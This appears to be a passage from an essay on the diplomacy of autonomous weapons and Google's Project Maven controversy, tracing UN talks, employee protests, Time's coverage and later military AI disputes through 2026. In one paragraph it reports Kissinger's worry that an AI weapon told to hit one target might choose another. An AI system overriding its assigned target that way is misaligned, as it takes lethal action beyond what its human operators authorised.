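Its members had agreed in 2013 to hold talks on autonomous weapons, which may be why Perrigo dates the start of the talks to that year. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Scharre correctly wrote in his September 2017 essay that countries had been meeting for three years.

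At a 2016 review conference, the members replaced the informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. The Campaign later called 2017 a "lost year for diplomacy". The experts who met in April 2018 could not have adopted a ban even if they had agreed on one, because only a conference of the member states in November could make formal decisions.

The deadlock continued, and Russell, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, accuses the United States and Russia of joining forces to prevent any discussion of a legally binding agreement. In 2021 the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. The review conference that December ended without a decision to negotiate a treaty. Kahn (2021) reported the failure for Fortune in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, and the rest of the headline suggested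 that it might be a good thing. In 2023 the members gave the experts the more modest task of formulating, "by consensus", the elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature, according to United Nations (2025) records. This allowed the experts to draft rules while their governments still disagreed about whether to be bound by them.

A United Nations transcript shows that the experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, and the Convention's 128 members met for another review conference that November. The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is more than four times the 22 in Time's feature, although those 22 had backed an outright ban and a binding agreement could be milder. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules.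 Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported for Reuters that on 21 November, after negotiating until past four in the morning, the members agreed to hold further talks and develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcoming the result as a mandate to begin drafting. The Red Cross regretted that the members had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement (ICRC, 2026). Some observers and former military officers now say that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the Convention, where no single government could block the result.

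## Google, Project Maven and the Pentagon in Time's coverage

In the spring of 2018, while diplomats in Geneva argued over a treaty, thousands of Google employees pressed the company to stop working on Project Maven. Within three months of the press revealing its role, Google agreed to leave the project. Time's feature on killer robots came out during the protest but does not mention it.

### What the software did

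Robert Work, then Deputy Defense Secretary, set up Maven in April 2017 because US drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. According to the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, the team would first train neural networks to identify 38 classes of object, chosen largely for the fight against the Islamic State. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, hoped each analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes Maven as the department's first attempt to use commercial-quality deep learning in a combat zone.

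Maven's software marked objects, such as vehicles, in video frames, and an analyst interpreted the marks. Someone else later made any decision to attack, so Maven was not an autonomous weapon. Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

That was a forecast, not a rule, and critics expected it to prove wrong. ICRAC's open letter *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, signed by more than 1,100 academics, predicted that commanders would come to trust the software and be tempted to cut back human review. The department already planned to install image analysis on the drones themselves, including armed ones. From there, the researchers wrote, it was "just a short step" to letting drones kill without supervision.

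The step requires little further engineering, because an armed drone that recognises objects reliably already has most of what it needs, so whether anyone takes it is a matter of policy. Agence France-Presse's *War, accelerated* (2026) reports that by 2026 Maven had become a battlefield system that combines satellite images, sensor data and troop intelligence, recommends strikes, and cuts the time from detection to attack from hours to seconds. Lawfare adds that it reportedly supported the American war against Iran that year. A person still decides whether to strike, so the critics' prediction has not literally come true. But they were right about the direction, because someone with seconds to approve a recommendation exercises much less judgement than an analyst studying a video.

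The researchers also raised an objection that would apply even if a human approved every strike. American forces had killed people because their pattern of behaviour looked suspicious, and had sometimes counted all adult men in an area as militants. Even if software correctly labelled a figure in a video as a man, the military could still wrongly count him as a militant.

### The protest and Google's withdrawal

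Google signed its Maven contract in September 2017. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, revealed the company's role on the technology site Gizmodo in March 2018, after employees had discussed it on an internal mailing list. Some employees were outraged, while others thought the project raised ethical questions that the company needed to discuss.

Wareham wrote to Google's leaders on 13 March on behalf of the Campaign. In the letter, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) published, she warned that identifying objects "could quickly blur" into identifying targets. She also reminded the company that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in January that countries needed to "demilitarize AI", and that Google DeepMind had told a British parliamentary committee in 2016 that it supported a treaty ban. She asked Google to explain its involvement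 in Maven, support a treaty and promise not to work on fully autonomous weapons, but did not ask it to cancel Maven.

On 4 April Shane and Wakabayashi reported that more than 3,100 Google employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to Pichai. By mid-May more than 4,000 had signed and about a dozen had resigned, according to Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018). One of those who resigned asked "then why am I still here?" after realising that they could not in good faith recommend that anyone join Google.

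Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff on 1 June that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. But The Intercept (2018) pointed out the same day that Google had not promised to turn down other military work on AI.

Six days later Google published its AI principles. Agence France-Presse's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported that the company would not use AI for weapons or to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", but would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, assured customers that the company was still doing everything it could within these limits to support the armed forces.

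Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles* records that Peter Asaro, who had helped write the researchers' letter, called the weapons pledge "really strong" but thought the surveillance clause too loose. Google had ruled out surveillance only where it violated international norms, and Asaro asked who decided what those norms were. The question mattered because Maven was a surveillance tool. Google could perhaps have argued that a second Maven contract complied with its principles, since the software itself injured nobody.

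### The arguments over the contract

IT-Online (2018) printed the employees' letter. They began by saying that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked Pichai to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They did not mention autonomous weapons. Their demand was much broader than the Campaign's, since it would cover an ordinary military radar, but Google could meet it without a treaty.

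Greene had already assured the employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. They answered that this excluded only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once the military had the technology it could easily use it to assist in those tasks. They were also not persuaded by the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part. "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," they wrote. They warned that the contract would irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to hire. This is a business argument, and it would lose its force if the public turned out not to mind.

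A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was supplying TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said the technology "flags images for human review" and was "for non-offensive uses only". Google also said the project would save lives, according to Digital Trends.

The point about open-source software is partly fair. Anyone can download TensorFlow, including the Pentagon, and Google can hardly answer for every use of it. But a customer does not need a contract to use free software. The researchers noted that Google was also providing engineering expertise, and Entrepreneur, relying on Gizmodo's reporting, put the contract's initial value at $15 million, with estimates that it could reach $250 million. Employees who helped adapt the software to drone video were much closer to its eventual use than developers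 of a general toolkit.

Calling Maven "non-offensive" was also generous. It had reportedly been in use against the Islamic State since December 2017, and Cukor had said that people and computers would work together "to increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". The claim about saving lives is harder to judge. Better software might help an analyst notice a school bus that a tired colleague would miss, but an analyst who gets through three times as much video may also find three times as many targets. Arkin's case for autonomous weapons has the same problem.

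The Pentagon's supporters argued that the country needed the best technology available. Work wrote that the Defense Department had to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Cukor said that the United States was in an AI arms race, that nobody sold a ready-made system, and that the military could build one only with commercial partners. The Intercept reported in March 2018 that the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, had compared the importance of AI with that of nuclear weapons in the 1940s. The board's chairman was Eric Schmidt, who had recently stepped down as executive chairman of Google's parent company.

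Losing Google hurt the Pentagon, which the Center for Public Integrity described as "reeling" and struggling to win over Silicon Valley. But the argument that the country needed this work does not fully address the employees' objection, which was about what Google should build rather than what the Pentagon should have. If other companies could do the work, Google's refusal did the country little harm, though it also achieved little beyond keeping Google out. Maven's growth after Google left suggests that this is roughly what happened. Scharre had made the same point in Time in 2017, arguing that restraint among companies lasts only until one of them breaks it.

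### What Time published

A few searches found no Time staff or wire report on the 2018 protest. Perrigo's feature of 9 April does not mention Google or Maven, although the New York Times had reported the employees' letter five days earlier.

Some of the people Perrigo quoted knew the Google story well. Wareham had written to the company four weeks earlier, Sharkey later signed the researchers' letter, and Scharre's think tank posted a notice of the New York Times report on its website. Perrigo did not connect the two stories, although campaigners had, including Human Rights Watch in its Geneva statement.

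One ordinary explanation is that Perrigo was writing about a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Maven was not an autonomous weapon. Five days may also have been too short to rework a long article. Keeping the stories apart also avoided a mistake that others made. In the headline of *Thousands of Google employees are worried*, Cassella (2018) told Science Alert readers that the employees feared their company would help create autonomous weapons, which went further than their letter.

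Still, the omission left readers with an odd picture of American military AI. Perrigo's main American example is a swarm of unarmed drones over California, although the Pentagon was already using machine learning in a war. Perrigo also reports that many people "in the tech community" worried about hidden bias in autonomous weapons, but not that thousands of people in that community were then protesting against a military contract. Because the feature is about diplomacy, it presents only governments as able to stop the technology. Three weeks later, by contrast, Eaves (2018) argued in *Tech workers revolt*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that data and AI had made it harder to say what a weapon is, or who makes one, and that this had left some technology workers unhappy with their employers' Pentagon contracts.

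One article is too little evidence to infer an editorial policy, and the searches found almost no other Time coverage of American military AI between the feature and the end of 2021. They found none by W.J. Hennigan, who covered the Pentagon for the magazine.

The exception is TIME's *Henry Kissinger’s Last Crusade*, a November 2021 interview with Schmidt and the former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, who had written a book on AI together. Schmidt says that "the thing we don't want" is weapons that launch automatically based on their own analysis of a situation. Kissinger says countries might build them anyway, because an attack may come faster than a human brain can analyse it, which gives each side an incentive to automate its response. He adds that an AI weapon told to hit one target might decide that another fits the criteria better, and that nobody can be sure what would happen if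 AI fighter planes from both sides met.

Schmidt proposed that countries agree to limit how fast such systems run. This differs from the Campaign's proposal, because a slow machine could still choose its own targets. Schmidt also said that the major countries were not discussing the problem. That may have been true of speed limits, but they had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, which the interviewer did not mention.

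The interviewer suggested to Schmidt that Google's success had helped create the problem of machines too fast for people. "I did, I am guilty," Schmidt replied. But the interview does not mention Maven or Schmidt's work for the Pentagon. Conger and Cameron had reported in 2018 that members of the Defense Innovation Board advised on Maven while Schmidt chaired the board. Schmidt's warning is not necessarily hypocritical, since a person can support software that helps analysts and oppose weapons that fire themselves, but readers would have needed to know about both positions to judge.

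### Later disputes over military AI

By 2024 Time was breaking news about Google's military customers. *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* (Perrigo, 2024) covered employees' opposition to Project Nimbus, a cloud computing and AI agreement between the Israeli government, Google and Amazon. A Google spokesperson told Time that Nimbus served ministries such as finance, health care and education. Days later, Time's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* described a draft contract under which Google would bill the defense ministry more than $1 million for consulting. The copy Time saw was unsigned, and Time said it had no evidence that the ministry used Google's cloud to choose targets.

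In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab's staff, signed a letter that linked to that report and asked the lab's leaders to cut off military users. TIME revealed the letter in August and reported that Google had done nothing the signatories asked. It also said that the 2018 principles had never ruled out selling AI to militaries and allowed potentially harmful technology if Google judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

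In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that the blog post announcing the new principles did not mention the removal.

The question of who sets the limits on autonomous weapons returned in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disagreed over what those limits should be, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Soon after the government banned Anthropic, OpenAI struck its own deal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for actions he called "opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). Google employees wrote to Pichai again that April, reminding the company that its leaders had made the right choice before. This time Google went ahead with a new Pentagon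 contract, and Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that the employees' leverage now looked limited. In May, DeepMind's British staff began trying to form a union.
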